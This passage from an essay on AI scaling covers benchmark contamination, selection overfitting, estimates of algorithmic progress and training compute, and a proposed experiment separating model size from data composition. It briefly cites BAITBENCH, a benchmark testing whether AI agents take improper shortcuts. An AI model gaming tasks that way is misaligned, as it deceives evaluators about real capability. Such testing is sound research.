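Contamination is hard to rule out because copies of test questions needn't be exact. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, reviews several ways contamination can happen. Filters that look for matching text can miss paraphrased questions. Developers may unknowingly train on a dataset derived from a benchmark. Examples from a single source can also end up in both the training data and the test.

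Developers can overfit to a test even if it never enters the training data. If they try many versions of a model on the same test and keep the best, the top score will be partly due to luck. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down by about 2 points. The best of the 20 will typically score almost 4 points above their true level. Choosing a training mix by its benchmark results carries this risk, and also gives the model more practice at the task.

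### How much comes from better algorithms

Models also improve over time at equal computation. Researchers usually call this *algorithmic progress* and measure it by how much less computation a new model needs to match an older one. Despite the name, the usual estimates include gains from better data as well as from better designs and training methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks. (Epoch AI's capability index uses the same approach.) They then assumed that

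capability = k log F + b

Here F is the training computation, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b covers everything else that makes a model better. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

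e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 per year

The estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues put the overall range at 1 (no progress) to 50.

Epoch AI describes this kind of analysis as a way to divide improvements between more training computation and better software. The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and about 0.3 units of that would have come from better software without any extra computation. Software's share is therefore slightly more than half, but estimates of its contribution range from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anything from about a fifth to nine tenths.

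But "software" here includes training data. Ho and colleagues hold data constant only within each generation of Llama, so any improvement in data between generations or companies raises b. The effect could be large. In the experiments on matching text to benchmarks, better data selection cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.1 compared with the best existing filter. At a rate of sixfold a year, this would count as about five months of algorithmic progress, even though the training algorithm is unchanged.

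Training on the test task can inflate the estimates too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much newer models had raised the best scores for a given amount of computation. After they gave all the models the same training on the test task, the improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Their sample ends before the first reasoning models, so the correction might be quite different for later progress.

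The formula also gives a clean split because it assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they don't have enough data to test this assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help more in larger training runs. His hypothetical example is *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. It might be equivalent to having 1.1 times the computation in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times in a run of 10^25. As in the two-by-two problem, a developer would credit the design with a factor of 1.1 if they adopted it before scaling up and 4 if they adopted it afterwards.

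In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the best available, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took much less. Outsiders had usually overestimated these totals. Some of the models' gains came from later training that left the pretraining loss almost unchanged. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the totals include this training.

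These figures are evidence that recent progress, at least at Anthropic, hasn't come mainly from ever larger training runs, though size could still play an important role. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more than 10^26 operations. Other companies may also differ. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data.

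Finding better algorithms also takes computation. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company may run thousands of experiments before it decides how to build a model. The model's training total excludes those experiments. It can also exclude the computation used to write artificial training text, or to train a larger model whose answers the new one imitates. For this reason, Ho and colleagues dropped models trained to imitate larger ones. An "algorithmic" gain could therefore depend on the scale of computation that the total leaves out.

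It is also hard to tell how much scale and data each contributed to the recent fall in OpenAI's loss figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger models or better methods could have caused the faster fall. But the loss is measured on OpenAI's own code, so adding more similar code to the training data could also have contributed.

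### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would train a model for every combination of parameter count, token count and text composition. It would then test the models on tasks shown to be absent from some of the training mixes. The loss-to-loss studies changed these factors separately but did not remove the test tasks from the training text.

The design has to deal with the fact that a longer run usually includes more examples of every task. To separate that from the effect of other text, researchers could compare four mixes. The amounts below are for one task, such as solving a particular kind of logic puzzle:

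| Mix | Task text in a run of 20 billion tokens | Task text in a run of 320 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Task and its close relatives removed | None | None |
| Relatives kept, task removed | None | None |
| Fixed amount of task text | 20 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
| Fixed share of task text | 20 million tokens | 320 million tokens |

General text would fill the rest of each run. If larger models did better even with the task and its relatives removed, that would be strong evidence that scale improves cross-task generalisation. Better results with only the relatives present would show transfer from similar tasks. If the amount of task text is fixed, any gain from a longer run must come from the other text. Keeping task text at a fixed share of the run matches what developers normally do when they scale up.

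For each mix m, the researchers could fit

score = a_m + s_m log(parameters) + t_m log(tokens)

If s_m were about the same for all four mixes, the effects of size and composition would add up, and it would make sense to give each a share of the credit. If s_m were much larger when the task text was present, the effect of size would depend on the data, and researchers would do better to report the two effects together than as separate percentages.

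This experiment would take a lot of computation but is feasible. Three model sizes (1, 4 and 16 billion parameters), three training lengths (20, 80 and 320 billion tokens) and four data mixes make 36 combinations. Training two models for each, to measure the effect of chance, would take about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half of what the general-text stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used. Tuning the learning rate for each mix would take more computation, but without it the researchers might rank the mixes wrongly. They could study four tasks in the same runs by rotating which task gets which treatment.

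Proving that a task is absent from the training data would probably be the hardest part. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) carefully checks for overlap on a small scale, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. It uses the full text of both, because a summary could hide an overlap. That makes about 5 million pairs, which is manageable, but a pretraining collection contains billions of documents. For those, researchers could reverse the benchmark-matching method by training a small classifier to recognise text that resembles the task and then removing that text.

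Even this would mainly catch text that looks like the task. A model can also learn the right procedure from a document in a different form, as when code for calculating slopes helped with questions in English. The researchers could add a few tasks with newly invented rules and treat any document found to influence the answers as a relative.

A model may score at chance on a kind of question absent from its training data because it can't handle the format, so every model should get the same short practice with the format on an unrelated subject. Recording the loss on the right answer as well as accuracy would reveal improvements too small to change how many questions a model gets right.

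Experiments on models of this size can't show what happens at 10^26 operations, particularly if the interaction between size and data changes with scale. The experiment also leaves out post-training. To include it, the researchers could apply the same reinforcement learning to two copies of each finished model, one with practice problems from the removed task and one without. That would show whether a larger base model improves more from the same practice, but it would double the number of models to test.
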